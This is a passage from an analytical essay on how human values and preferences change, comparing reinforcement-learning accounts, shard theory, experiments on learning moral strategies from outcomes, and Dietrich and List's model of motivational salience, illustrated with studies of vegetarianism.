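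On its own, this mechanism would make values too durable. The former dancer would have kept her love of ballet unless something unpleasant had displaced it. Byrnes's account allows for some drift, because a thought also takes on the valence of whatever thought usually follows it. If the thought of owning up regularly leads the boy to the pleasant idea that he is an honest person, his feeling about honesty should last, but it should fade if the thought leads to nothing in particular. This plausibly distinguishes a value from a passing enthusiasm, but to predict which someone has, an observer would need to know what she usually thinks next.

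A value might also supply its own reward. The neuroscientist and AI researcher Beren Millidge suggests that the brain's cortex, where abstract concepts are represented, sends signals to the regions that compute reward. An abstract idea such as honesty could then trigger a reward that trains the person to be more honest. In the boy's case, r would stay above zero at his aunt's house, because the thought of having told the truth would now produce the reward that the hug used to produce. But the reward function would then no longer be fixed, and a theory that uses this idea has to explain how a concept comes to trigger reward and why most concepts never do.

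A much simpler reason aversions can last is that people avoid what they fear. Someone who always refuses to go to the zoo never has the uneventful visits that would reduce her fear, so her estimate of how bad a visit would be doesn't change.

### Do learned likes fade?

Psychologists studied a simple version of this process long before anyone applied it to AI. Schmidt and De Houwer (2012) define *evaluative conditioning* as a change in how much someone likes one thing caused by pairing it with another. An experimenter might repeatedly show a stranger's face just before a picture of a puppy, and a second face just before a picture of a wound. Later the participants see each face alone and rate it. Walther, Weil and Langer (2011) explain that testing the face alone matters because the experiment is meant to find out whether the face itself now has a good or bad feeling attached to it.

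Walther and colleagues report an earlier finding that the effect grows with repetition and levels off after about 20 pairings. *Evaluative conditioning in humans* (Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues, 2010) combined the results of many such experiments and found a similar pattern. The temporal-difference rule also produces a curve that rises and then flattens. With α at 0.5, the boy's estimate would be within 1 per cent of its limit after seven hugs. An α of about 0.14 would bring it to 95 per cent of the limit after 20 pairings. However, many other learning rules produce a curve of the same shape, so the match gives little reason to prefer this one.

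The rules differ more in what they predict once the pairings stop. With α at 0.14, ten presentations of the face alone should remove nearly four-fifths of the liking. Baeyens and colleagues (1988) tested this kind of procedure, called extinction, and found that it had no effect on acquired likes and dislikes. The differences were still there two months later. Hofmann and colleagues later found evidence that extinction can weaken acquired likes, so the claim that it has no effect is probably wrong. Still, these feelings last better than an estimate of future reward should. Participants went on liking the face even when they no longer had any reason to expect a puppy after it.

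But if experimenters make people dislike the picture that originally made a face attractive, such as a picture of a puppy, the face loses some of its appeal too, even though it was never shown with anything unpleasant. If the pairing had only attached a number to the face, that number would not have changed, so people must have kept some connection between the face and the picture. For the face to keep its full appeal, they seem to need to go on liking the puppy, though they do not need to expect to see it.

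If values worked the same way, the boy would remain honest without hugs, but he might become less honest if he fell out with his mother. His honesty would then be something between an intrinsic and an instrumental value, which fits neither of Sotala's two categories. But the findings about faces are weak evidence about honesty, because a slight preference for one stranger's face over another requires no sacrifice and guides few choices. Researchers also still discuss how automatic the effect is and how much of it occurs outside the laboratory.

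### Wanting and liking

A rating of a face measures liking. Liking something and being driven to pursue it usually go together, but the neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that separate brain processes control them. For food, *liking* is roughly how good it tastes, and *wanting* is appetite or craving. Some interventions suppress one without affecting the other. A theory of how reward attaches value to concepts therefore has to specify whether that value is liking or wanting.

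Sotala chooses liking. He conjectures that what people enjoy is closer to what truly matters to them, and that wanting something without liking it resembles a compulsion, though he says this needs more investigation. The conjecture fits the gambler who hates every minute at the machine, but it is harder to square with a man who spends a year nursing his dying father and enjoys none of it. Few people would doubt that he values what he is doing. Sotala could reply that the good feeling is attached to the idea of looking after his father rather than to the hours spent doing it. But the man may get no pleasure from the idea either, and may only be convinced that he has to do it.

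Byrnes's valence is closer to wanting than to enjoyment. The first post of Byrnes's *Valence series* describes it as a signal that determines whether a thought stays in mind. When someone thinks of opening the window, a positive valence keeps the thought going and she probably gets up, while a negative one makes her brain drop the thought and try another. Byrnes compares this to a bacterium that keeps swimming while things are going well and otherwise turns in a random direction. Someone in a cold house may go upstairs for a sweater without enjoying the climb, because the thought of getting the sweater has a positive valence.

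Valence belongs to thoughts, so an activity such as going to the gym has no fixed valence. Byrnes treats the valence of a thought as roughly a weighted average over the concepts in it, with more weight on whatever the person is attending to. Suppose that for one woman, keeping a New Year's resolution has a valence of +4 and a loud, cold room has a valence of −6. If 70 per cent of her attention is on the resolution and 30 per cent is on the room, the thought of going to the gym has a valence of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = +1, and she goes. If the proportions are reversed, the valence is −3 and she stays at home.

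The averaging rule has obvious exceptions. A doctor who hates malaria loves the thought of wiping it out, although that thought contains the concept of malaria. Byrnes answers that "malaria as something to fight" is a separate concept with positive valence. That may be true, but if every exception can count as a new concept, the rule is hard to refute until someone explains how to identify the concepts in advance.

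On this view, a feeling about a broad concept is a rule of thumb for judging plans and outcomes that involve it. Byrnes mentions a friend with whom he mostly agrees about particular economic policies, although "capitalism" has positive associations for him and negative ones for the friend. These feelings do not lead them to support different policies because they also disagree about what counts as capitalism. This is a difficulty for any theory that derives people's preferences from their feelings about concepts, since an observer who knew only how each felt about capitalism would predict disagreements that do not exist.

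Valence also differs from what people call their values. A smoker who is trying to quit finds the thought of a cigarette appealing and the thought of herself as someone with such urges unappealing. If someone asks what she values, she will mention her health and not the cigarette. According to Byrnes, this is because speaking is an action, and these words appeal to her mostly because of how they reflect on her, in her own eyes and in other people's. She can be sincere and still smoke an hour later. He is willing to define a person's values as whatever she says they are, and he accepts that they may then have little influence on what she does. They still have some effect, since someone who values friendship but is a bad friend will feel guilty or make excuses.

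Wanting is also hard to explain with the update rule. Rats normally dislike very salty water. Sotala cites an experiment in which salt-deprived rats began to want it before they had tasted it in that condition, so they had no rewarding experience to learn from. An estimate based on their past encounters would have led them to avoid it. Sotala takes the result as a sign that affect and wanting depend on the state of the body, as a value function should. But the rule can adjust its estimate for a state only after the animal has been in it, so something else must have turned the old aversion into a craving. If human wants can also change without new experience, a complete record of someone's past rewards would not be enough to predict what they want.

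### Shard theory

In Sotala's model, a concept acquires a feeling and the feeling guides choice. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory (2022) leaves out the feeling. They hold that reward strengthens whatever thoughts led up to it, and that each strengthened pattern then influences decisions in situations like the one in which it formed. They call such an influence a *shard*. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, gives the example of someone who finds it rewarding to see a friend smile. The reward strengthens the thoughts that came before the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. With repetition, these thoughts form a friendship shard, which is active when friends are around or on the person's mind.

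Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who likes juice. At first she grabs a pouch within reach, and the sweet taste strengthens the impulse to grab nearby pouches. Later she sees one across the room and crawls to it, and the taste strengthens the impulse to crawl towards pouches she sees. Once she knows the house well enough to think about things she can't see, the taste strengthens thoughts about where the pouches might be. By then she can plan to get juice. Reward has made her care about juice rather than reward itself, because the thoughts that came before the sweet taste were about juice, not reward.

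Defenders of the theory use this last point to explain why most people do not simply pursue as much pleasure as they can. The theory also fits the fact that people often behave inconsistently. A man can be generous with his friends and ruthless at the office without ranking kindness against profit overall, because different shards are active in the two places. On this view, he has no single utility function for an observer to infer from his behaviour. But shard theory leaves open how long a shard lasts once the reward stops, much as Sotala's model does.

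There is good evidence that past rewards influence people in this automatic way. In experiments published in 2016, participants searched displays for circles of a particular colour, and some colours earned them money. Circles in those colours later caught their attention at once, and the effect was stronger in people who released more dopamine.

Critics of shard theory accept this but object that attention also works from the top down. A student can keep her mind on a dull lecture because she has decided to, and neuroscientists attribute this control to a different brain network from the one that responds to things that stand out. A man who reaches for a carton of juice in the office fridge may stop when he remembers that it belongs to a colleague. Shard theorists can reply that remembering the colleague activates another shard, one concerned with fairness or with staying out of trouble.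 They give the same explanation when concern for health makes someone avoid the sweet shop. Critics respond that if such concerns reliably prevailed over temptation, nobody would need to diet. This reply is weak because shard theory never implied that they always do.

The critics have a stronger objection, which is that people acquire some values without any rewarding experience of their own. People imitate one another from infancy, and much of what shapes their long-term plans comes from what others have told or shown them. For example, someone may resolve never to eat whale after reading a single article, though she has never seen a whale or had the chance to eat one. Shard theorists would have to find the reward that built this concern, perhaps approval she once received for being kind to a cat, and then explain why the concern extended to whales but not to wasps. Experience also cannot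 account for everything, since a dog that grew up in the same house as a child would not end up with the child's values.

### Concepts that come from other people

Millidge argues that people take most of their values from the culture around them, and that these values exist mainly as abstract concepts within a web of language. His account focuses on these values. He calls it speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

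In his account, the brain first learns to predict what it will see and hear, including what people will say. To do this, it places concepts in a kind of internal space, where concepts that tend to occur together are close to each other. People talk a lot about right and wrong, so ideas such as fairness and loyalty are prominent in this space. The brain then learns to associate reward with regions of the space, helped by the praise and blame that come with the words. Because it cannot learn about every concept separately, it treats neighbouring concepts as similarly good or bad.

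A feeling can therefore spread between two ideas because people keep mentioning them together. A student who approves of cycling and constantly hears the same people talk about cycling and vegetarianism may come to like vegetarianism, although neither idea supports the other. Millidge uses this to explain why political opinions on unrelated questions cluster, and why repetition works as propaganda. He adds that culture has most influence on people who are fed and safe, because food and pain give them little guidance and they rely instead on their sense of what someone like them should do.

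Byrnes objects to Millidge's emphasis on language. Many words have several meanings, and people can easily care about what a word refers to in one sense but not in another. Some people struggle to put their values into words, and people differ in how much inner speech they have. Byrnes also denies that basic rewards stop influencing people who are comfortable, because he thinks the wish to impress one's friends is as basic as hunger. Millidge largely concedes the point about language, explaining that by "linguistic" he meant abstract, high-level representations, which he thinks mostly line up with language. He also agrees that status is rewarding in itself, but points out that people seek it by living up to whatever the people around them admire, so the same drive can lead people to become monks or bankers, depending on where they live.

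After these concessions, Byrnes and Millidge agree that people learn abstract concepts, that feelings attach to these concepts and spread among them, and that social rewards cause much of this attachment. Millidge disagrees more with Sotala, over what forms the concepts. Sotala holds that animals and people group situations by the reward they lead to, while Millidge thinks people group things by what helps them predict the world and what others say, and that reward attaches value to the resulting concepts afterwards.

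Sotala admits that his framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions, and that it would not have predicted the known result that less emotional people tend to favour the greater overall good in moral dilemmas. Comparing it with Millidge's account does suggest a test. Suppose two sisters grow up hearing the same talk about hunting, but only one goes along, and she loves it. If reward forms concepts, she should come to group things differently from her sister, so that wet mornings, dogs and silence belong together. If prediction forms concepts, and hunting teaches her little that she hadn't already learned from the talk, the sisters should group these things in much the same way and differ only in how they feel about them.

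## Learning from the outcomes of moral choices

If reward can attach value to an idea such as honesty, people whose honest acts turn out well should develop different moral convictions from people whose honest acts turn out badly. Psychologists have begun to test this by letting volunteers make moral choices and controlling the outcomes. Their experiments rely on a distinction between two ways of learning from outcomes.

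### Two ways to learn from results

In *model-free* learning, a person keeps a score for each kind of act and adjusts it after every result, as the boy did with his confessions. The score reflects how well the act has turned out, but not why. In *model-based* learning, a person learns what leads to what, and chooses by working out the likely results of each act and how good they would be. *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* (Ayars, 2016) illustrates the difference with rats that had learned to press a lever for food. Rats with brain damage that blocked model-based control kept pressing the lever even when they were full and no longer wanted the food.

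In *Action, Outcome, and Value*, Cushman (2013) proposed that people condemn certain acts largely because of model-free learning, in which an action's value depends on its past results. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone flips a switch to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the trolley's path. Most people would divert the trolley, but only a small minority would push the man. According to Cushman, pushing people has led to tears and punishment since childhood, so it has a low value even when it would save lives, whereas flipping a switch has no such history.

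Cushman cites an experiment in which volunteers performed pretend violence, such as firing a fake gun at someone or banging a toy baby on a table. Their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion, although they knew nobody would be hurt. The reaction was weaker when they watched someone else do the same, even though watching should bring real injuries to mind just as easily. In other studies, people who said stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife would upset them were less willing to approve of sacrificing one person to save five, even when two years separated the tests.

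In *Models of morality*, Crockett (2013) gave a similar account and added a reflex that makes people hold back from anything they expect to be unpleasant. The reflex may even stop them from thinking a plan through beyond the first death it involves. This would explain why people object more to killing someone as a means of saving five others than as a side effect of saving them. People can stop thinking about a death that is a side effect and still count the five lives saved, but when the death is the means, the rescue comes after it, so they stop thinking before they reach the rescue. Crockett also suggests that people could come to condemn violence they have never tried by watching others or imagining the consequences.

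Ayars objects that finding an act unpleasant is different from thinking it wrong. A trainee nurse may hate drawing blood without thinking it immoral. The theory also has to be flexible about what gets a score. Few people have had bad experiences with putting things in drinks, so to explain why they condemn poisoning, the low score must belong to something broader, such as killing a person. Above all, Ayars found little evidence for the theory's central prediction, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgments. The fake gun experiment doesn't provide that evidence, because the volunteers had presumably all learned much the same lessons about hurting people.

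### Thirteen dilemmas with outcomes

In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) deliberately gave people different histories of outcomes. Their four experiments had 2,328 participants in total. Each participant faced 13 dilemmas, adapted from real events, in which a moral rule favoured one choice and a simple count of costs and benefits favoured the other.

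One dilemma is set on a sinking ferry in 1987. The participant imagines being halfway up a rope ladder while a man just below her, frozen by fear or cold, blocks everyone behind him. She rates how morally right it would be to push him off and decides whether to do it. She then reads what happened and rates the outcome from −100 (extremely bad) to 100 (extremely good).

The researchers had randomly assigned her to one of two conditions. In the first, weighing costs and benefits always led to the better outcome. If she pushed the man, he died but all the others escaped, and if she left him there, everyone behind her drowned. In the second, following the rule always did. If she left the man alone, he soon stumbled and fell, and the others climbed to safety. If she pushed him, his foot caught the ladder and brought it down, so nobody else could get out.

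Participants could not do well just by learning to say yes. In eight dilemmas, the proposed act was the one a person would choose by weighing good and bad consequences. In the other five, the person would choose it by following a rule. One of these proposed acts was quitting a job at a laboratory that develops vaccines by experimenting on animals.

In the first experiment, the share of participants who made the cost-benefit choice rose from 52 per cent in the first dilemma to 68 per cent in the last when such choices turned out well. It fell from 56 to 44 per cent when following rules turned out well. Judgments of what was morally right changed less than choices, and the change was statistically significant in only some of the experiments.

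Maier and colleagues also asked what people had learned. In some of their models, people learn about strategies, meaning following rules or weighing costs and benefits. In others, people learn only whether to carry out the proposed act. When weighing costs and benefits led to good outcomes, the strategy models best explained the choices of 86 to 93 per cent of participants in the three experiments where the researchers fitted them. When following rules led to good outcomes, they best explained the choices of only 28 to 42 per cent. The researchers suggest this is because weighing costs and benefits is a single strategy, whereas the relevant rule changes from one dilemma to the next. For example, having learned not to kill does little to help a participant decide whether to buy stolen records that would convict tax evaders.

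After the dilemmas, participants answered a questionnaire on whether it is right to harm some people to help others. In the first three experiments, participants for whom weighing costs and benefits had turned out well approved of such harm more than the others did, by 0.42 to 0.56 standard deviations. The answers differed in this way even though psychologists often treat them as a stable personality trait.

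The evidence from donations is weaker. In the second experiment, participants divided £200 between a charity that supports conventional medical research and one that promotes trials in which researchers infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine development. They knew that the experimenters would carry out one participant's decision. The group for whom weighing costs and benefits had led to good outcomes gave the second charity an average of £97.70, compared with £86.73 from the other group, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The third experiment had about twice as many people and three donation decisions but found no significant difference across all participants.

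The difference was clearer among people whose choices suggested that they were learning about strategies. In the fourth experiment, participants took the questionnaire and made the donations about two hours later on average, in what looked like an unrelated study by another university. The effects still appeared among the strategy learners, and a wish to please the original experimenters is unlikely to explain them. But the researchers identified these learners from the same choices that the outcomes had influenced. Somebody who already liked weighing costs and benefits might look more like a learner when doing so led to good outcomes, so the two groups of learners may have differed from the start. The questionnaire results from the first three experiments avoid this problem because they compare all participants.

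### Scoring a strategy or predicting its results

The strategy model that fitted most of these learners best is model-based and uses Bayesian updating to estimate the chance that each strategy will lead to a good outcome. Suppose a participant starts as if she had already seen cost-benefit choices succeed twice and fail twice. If she then makes three such choices and all turn out well, she raises her estimate of their chance of success from 50 per cent to (2 + 3) / (4 + 3), or about 71 per cent.

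Two other measures in the second experiment suggest that people were learning to predict results. After the dilemmas, participants expected better results from whichever strategy had worked for them. When they imagined firing a fake gun at someone, the two groups felt about equally upset, whereas model-free learning should have made the act feel worse to those who had seen rule-breaking end badly. Maier and colleagues caution that the task was not designed to separate the two kinds of learning, and that participants might have inferred their expectations from their feelings about the strategies.

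Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* (2025), designed a task for that purpose. A wagon full of explosives and pathogens is rolling towards a junction, and the participant has to send it left or right. The left track leads to a reservoir, and if the wagon explodes there, about 100 people will catch a disease that kills 2 per cent of its victims. The right track is closed, and the wagon may kill a colleague who is working on it. Either way, there is a chance that nobody will be harmed, and this chance drifts during the experiment. A computer sends the wagon down the track the participant did not choose 30 per cent of the time. Each of the 130 participants in the final sample made this choice 125 times.

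The computer errors make it possible to tell the two kinds of learning apart. Suppose a participant chooses the colleague's track, but the computer sends the wagon to the reservoir and nobody gets hurt. If her learning is model-free, she will be more likely to choose the colleague's track again, because that choice ended well. If it is model-based, she will conclude that the reservoir is safer than she thought. If her estimate for the reservoir rises from 0 to 0.5 while her estimate for the colleague's track stays at 0, choosing the reservoir is worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 to her and choosing the colleague's track only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so she should switch. The table shows the prediction for each kind of learning and how often participants repeated their previous choice.

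| Where the wagon went | Outcome | Model-free prediction | Model-based prediction | Choices repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen track | Good | Repeat more | Repeat more | 90.2% |
| Chosen track | Bad | Repeat less | Repeat less | 87.0% |
| Other track | Good | Repeat more | Repeat less | 88.6% |
| Other track | Bad | Repeat less | Repeat more | 88.7% |

The outcome mattered when the wagon went where the participant had sent it, but not when it went the other way. A mixture of the two kinds of learning would produce this pattern, because their effects add in the first case and cancel in the second. When Tahmasebi and colleagues fitted a model that combined both, the average weight was 45 per cent for model-based learning and 55 per cent for model-free learning.

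The effect is small, since people repeated their choice almost nine times in ten whatever the outcome. They also faced the same dilemma every time, so they may have learned which track to pick or which key to press rather than a moral strategy. Tahmasebi and colleagues acknowledge this and plan experiments with varied dilemmas.

Other evidence links model-free learning more directly to moral attitudes. In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (2020), Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues found that people relied more on model-free learning when learning to avoid harming someone else than when learning to avoid harm to themselves. In an exploratory analysis of 36 people, they also found that people who more strongly rejected harming one person to help others tended to be more model-free when protecting others (a correlation of 0.37). This fits Cushman's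 proposal, but the estimate is imprecise because the sample was small, and the correlation could arise without either trait causing the other.

### Learning whom to care about, and learning from other people's judgments

Outcomes might also change how much a person cares about others. In the model of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, a child adopts the weights that people she loves give to other people's welfare. Spiteri, Maier and Lieder (2026) propose in *A computational theory of learning moral weights* that people learn these weights by reinforcement. If a trader takes a stranger's interests into account and the deal goes better than she expected, she gives strangers more weight next time, or less if it goes worse.

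Spiteri and colleagues tested the idea only in simulations. They placed some agents in markets, where agents gain by cooperating with strangers, and others in settings where agents gain by exploiting strangers. The resulting differences match those found between real communities, both in how much people in small-scale societies give away in the dictator game, where one player alone decides how to divide money with another, and in how many lost letters people returned in 188 Italian municipalities. The simulations show that the mechanism could produce such patterns, but not that it did. The same patterns would appear if already trusting communities were more likely to develop markets.

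People also learn from what others think of a choice. In *Social Learning Shapes Moral Strategy Selection*, Calcott and Cushman (2025) compared two accounts of this learning. In the first, other people's judgments sway a choice temporarily without changing the person's moral outlook. In the second, their feedback changes that outlook directly, so the effect persists. The second account fitted the data better. This evidence is preliminary, because the short conference abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect. Even a lasting change may occur because people treat a widely shared judgment as evidence of what is right, which would be closer to inference than to reinforcement.

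### Learning values or learning what works

A participant can learn from an outcome only if she already considers it good or bad. The man on the ladder dies in all four versions of the ferry story, so the good outcomes differ from the bad ones only in whether the other passengers survive. Participants presumably cared about that before they began. Maier and colleagues use people's own ratings of the outcomes as the reward in their model-free models, and they say that this sidesteps the question of how people decide what is good. Defenders of fixed preferences can therefore accept all the results. They can argue that participants wanted to save lives throughout and learned which way of deciding saves more lives.

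Some experiments seem to escape this objection. In *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025), people learned arbitrary rules from feedback about which behaviour was morally correct. Because the rules were arbitrary, participants did not already care about them. Most settled on the response the feedback favoured within 30 trials, and they kept using the rules after the feedback stopped. But they may have learned only which answers someone else counted as correct, like the adults who worked out what Glerks were allowed to wear.

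The questionnaire results in Maier and colleagues' experiments are harder to explain as learning about what works. One statement describes harming an innocent person as necessary to help several others. Because the harm is assumed to help, a participant who had only changed her mind about how often such plans succeed should have no reason to answer differently. Yet the two groups' overall scores differed by about half a standard deviation. Perhaps the outcomes had changed how much people cared about the rule against harming others. But people don't always accept a questionnaire's assumptions, and someone who has just read about several such plans going wrong may doubt that this one would work. Maier and colleagues think the questionnaire may measure how far people rely on rules to make decisions, rather than what they ultimately care about.

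The donations are weaker evidence that participants' values changed, because those who had seen cost-benefit choices succeed had some reason to expect more from a charity that makes such a choice. The effects also carried over to an apparently unrelated study, but this doesn't strengthen the evidence, since a general belief about what works would carry over just as well as a value.

Model-free learning could lead a person to value a means for its own sake. Just as the rats kept pressing the lever for food they no longer wanted, someone might keep following a rule after she has stopped expecting it to do any good. To test this, researchers could tell participants after the dilemmas that their outcomes had been assigned at random and so are not evidence of which strategy works better in real life. Participants would then state again what they expect from each strategy, and face new dilemmas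 in which the results of both options are certain. If they had learned only what works, their expectations and choices should both return to those of people who had never seen the outcomes. If their expectations returned but their choices did not, something other than their beliefs about results must have changed.

Even this would not show whether experience can change which outcomes people count as good. To test that, researchers would need to start with outcomes that participants are indifferent to and see whether they come to care about them. Maier and colleagues rewrote the outcomes that people in a pilot study had found fairly neutral, which made the lessons clearer but removed the cases in which participants might have come to care about something new.

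## Changes in which features matter

The student in the canteen may have known all along that farm animals suffer and only later begun to care. Dietrich and List built their model of preference change for cases like this.

### Two axioms and a sum

In the model, each alternative has several *features*, such as its taste, its price and the suffering it caused. Only some features have *motivational salience*, meaning that they affect the person's preferences. A wine drinker may know that one bottle is more acidic than another and still choose only by colour, sweetness and price. The person has one preference ranking for each possible set of salient features, though she may be aware of only the current one.

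Two axioms connect these rankings. The first is that only salient features motivate, so a person is indifferent between two alternatives that are alike on every salient feature. The second, in its simple form, is that when another feature becomes salient, her preference between two alternatives can change only if they differ on that feature. For instance, if price becomes salient, her ranking of two dishes that have the same price doesn't change. The theorem needs only a weaker version of the second axiom, which is that if every possible addition to S would change her preference between two alternatives, they must differ on at least one feature outside S.

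Dietrich and List assume that each ranking is complete, transitive and free of sudden jumps. They also assume at least three effective features, meaning features that would give the person some preference if they alone were salient. They prove that both axioms then hold exactly when a single family of utility functions represents all her rankings:

u_S(x) = Σ vⱼ(xⱼ), summed over the features j in S

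Here xⱼ is the position of alternative x on feature j, and vⱼ gives that position a score. The scores do not depend on S.

The proof starts with two dishes that cost the same and differ only in taste and suffering, the two salient features. By the first axiom, the price they share does not affect their order, because price is not salient. By the second, their order stays the same if price becomes salient too, because they cost the same. So even when all three features are salient, the order of the two dishes does not depend on their shared price. The same holds for any other group of features, a property called separability. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1960 that a continuous, separable ranking over three or more such features can be written as a sum. Only this step requires three features, since any utility function of the form above satisfies both axioms, however few features there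 are.

Suppose meat scores 3 on taste and −3 on suffering, and lentils score 1 on taste and 0 on suffering. While only taste is salient, the student prefers meat by 2 points. When suffering also becomes salient, meat's total falls to 0 and she prefers lentils by 1 point, though none of her beliefs has changed. The table adds price, where meat scores −1, because it costs more, and lentils score 0.

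| Salient features | Meat | Lentils | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Indifferent |
| Taste | 3 | 1 | Meat by 2 |
| Price | −1 | 0 | Lentils by 1 |
| Suffering | −3 | 0 | Lentils by 3 |
| Taste, price | 2 | 1 | Meat by 1 |
| Taste, suffering | 0 | 1 | Lentils by 1 |
| Price, suffering | −4 | 0 | Lentils by 4 |
| All three | −1 | 1 | Lentils by 2 |

Three pairs of scores produce all eight rows. Under the axioms, the student's preferences change in an orderly way because the scores stay fixed and only S changes. Without the axioms, she could have eight unrelated rankings, and someone who knew seven could not work out the eighth.

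Dietrich and List apply the model to voters, who prefer parties close to their own position. Suppose party A is 1 unit away from a voter on economics and 4 on social questions, while party B is 2 units away on economics and 1 on social questions. She votes for A if only economics is salient to her, but for B if both issues are, because B is then 3 units away in total and A is 5. A politician can therefore win her vote by changing which issues are salient to her, without changing her view of where either party stands. Dietrich and List cite research on the United States, where income and class strongly predicted voting in 1960 but race had become the main dividing line by 2000. Parties can also change their positions over forty years, so this history illustrates the mechanism but does not prove that it was at work.

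Adding up the values of separate features is a strong assumption, because a diner who likes garlic and likes chocolate may not like them together. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List 2012) drops this assumption. It gives the person a fixed ranking of whole combinations of features, called a weighing relation, and lets only the set of salient features change. Under its second axiom, which is weaker here, a newly salient feature cannot change the preference between two alternatives if neither has that feature. The model also allows one feature to crowd out another. For example, Richard Titmuss's comparison of paid blood donors in the United States with unpaid ones in Britain suggested that people who think about the money may lose sight of the good they are doing.

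Stigler and Becker's complaint that a change of taste can explain anything would apply to this model too if researchers could choose S freely after the fact. Dietrich and List answer that researchers have to say in advance which situations make which features salient. Even a modest assumption, such as that no more than three yes-or-no features can be salient at once, can make the model testable. A person could then sort alternatives into at most 2³ = 8 ranks, so finding someone who distinguished nine would refute the model combined with this assumption.

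### Redescribing the change as learning

A defender of fixed preferences can describe these changes as learning by describing the outcomes in more detail. Suppose the student has always assigned a utility of 3 to eating a burger with an easy mind, 0 to eating one with a troubled mind, and 1 to eating lentils. At first she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a burger will trouble her, so its expected utility is 2.7. After watching a film about slaughterhouses, she raises her estimate to 90 per cent, and the expected utility falls to 0.3. She switches to lentils just as she would if suffering had become salient, but on this account she has only learned about her own reactions.

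Dietrich and List doubt that this works in general. Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability from zero, so the student must have thought from the start that a burger might trouble her. Learning also doesn't easily explain why people guard against their own later preferences. A man fighting alcohol addiction may refuse to enter a bar because he expects the wine inside to tempt him. If his preferences were fixed and entering the bar could only give him new information, he would have no reason to stop himself from acting on it.

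A feature can also lose its salience for someone who still knows about it. In Dietrich and List's example, a poor person grows rich and no longer cares about poverty, although she remembers everything she knew about it. The student might also go back to eating burgers during her exams, even though she could still recite the inspection reports. Dietrich and List argue that Bayesian learning would make many changes irreversible, because it only rules possibilities out.

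This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the remaining possibilities can still become more or less probable. If the student eats a burger in exam week and feels fine, she can lower her estimated probability of being troubled from 90 per cent back to 10. The defender can also suppose that the man outside the bar dislikes resisting temptation, which would give him a reason to stay out even if his preferences were fixed. Only the argument about zero probabilities rules out redescription entirely, and it applies only to people who had never considered the possibility.

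The reply does show the redescription's drawbacks. In exam week, the student supposedly learns that animal suffering no longer troubles her, but that is the very change that needs explaining. To keep her preferences simple, the defender must also assume that she already had probabilities and utilities for all such states of mind, including how she might feel on any future date, which makes her beliefs implausibly complicated.

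Dietrich and List think a better way to keep preferences fixed is to define them over alternatives as the person perceives them. While only taste is salient, the student sees a burger as something delicious. Once suffering is salient too, she sees it as something delicious that an animal suffered for, which she would always have ranked below lentils. The mathematics is the same as before, and Dietrich and List treat which description is more accurate as a question for psychology. Their model therefore departs less from Stigler and Becker than it first seems, since both explain change by something about the person that stays constant.

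Grüne-Yanoff, in *David M. Kreps, Arguing About Tastes*, describes other economists who accept that motivations change but hold that, for the topics and periods economists study, these changes matter only when information causes them. Even if they are right about economics, the psychological question remains open.

### What the model leaves out

Dietrich and List deliberately leave open why a feature becomes salient, though they mention attention, emotion, awareness and a fuller understanding of what something is like as possible causes. The model also takes the list of features as given, so it does not cover features a person has no concept of yet. In the basic version, salience is all or nothing, so the model cannot represent animal suffering mattering to the student a little in March and a lot in May.

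The fixed scores raise a further problem. Suffering gives meat a score of −3 even before it has affected the student's choices. Dietrich and List suggest that the weighing relation may be a disposition, which here would mean that she would rank dishes this way if suffering became salient. But suppose her flatmate watches the same film and afterwards minds the suffering only slightly. Under the model, his score was perhaps −0.5 all along, though nothing in either person's earlier choices could have revealed the difference. The student's change then looks more like value discovery than value change, because she has begun to act on a latent attitude. To test whether the score is fixed, researchers would have to wait until suffering had lost its salience and regained it, then check whether the score was still −3.

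### How eating meat becomes a moral issue

Psychologists call changes like the student's *moralization*. *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian* (Rozin, Markwith and Stoess, 1997) defines it as the process by which something morally neutral acquires a moral component, as cigarette smoking did in the United States. The paper gives divorce as an example of the reverse. If moralization is a change in salience, it should add a moral feature to S and leave people's attitudes to other features, such as taste, unchanged.

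Rozin and colleagues analysed questionnaires from 103 people who avoided meat or were reluctant to eat it. They compared 36 people whose first reasons had been moral or ecological with 26 whose first reasons had been about health. The moral group rejected a wider range of animal foods, scoring 23.8 on a scale from 9 to 27, against 19.9 for the health group. This group also found meat more disgusting, scoring 9.9 out of a possible 13.5, against 6.9. The researchers had expected the moral group to dislike the taste, smell, texture and appearance of meat more as well, but found no significant difference. The moral group rated these qualities at 13.4 out of 36 in total, and the health group rated them at 15.5.

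The similar ratings fit Dietrich and List's model, because adding suffering to S should not change the score for taste. But both averages are well below the scale's midpoint of 20, and Rozin and colleagues report that many participants had gone from liking meat to disliking it. They cite an earlier survey in which only 12 per cent of vegetarians said they had given up meat because they disliked it. Many still craved it for a time, but even former meat lovers eventually found the smell nauseating. So it seems the score for taste can change, whether people give up meat for moral reasons or for their health.

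Another question is even harder to fit into the model. Participants imagined a drop of meat broth, too small to taste, accidentally falling into a soup they liked. The more strongly they agreed with moral and ecological reasons for avoiding meat, the less they liked the idea of the soup (a correlation of −0.55, or −0.51 after controlling for health reasons). Someone for whom only taste and suffering were salient should be indifferent to the drop, because it cannot be tasted and nobody harmed an animal in order to spill it. Dietrich and List could add "contains meat" as a feature, but the result fits more naturally with theories in which a bad feeling attaches to the concept of meat. Because participants answered only once, the study cannot show whether the disgust came before or after the moral reasons.

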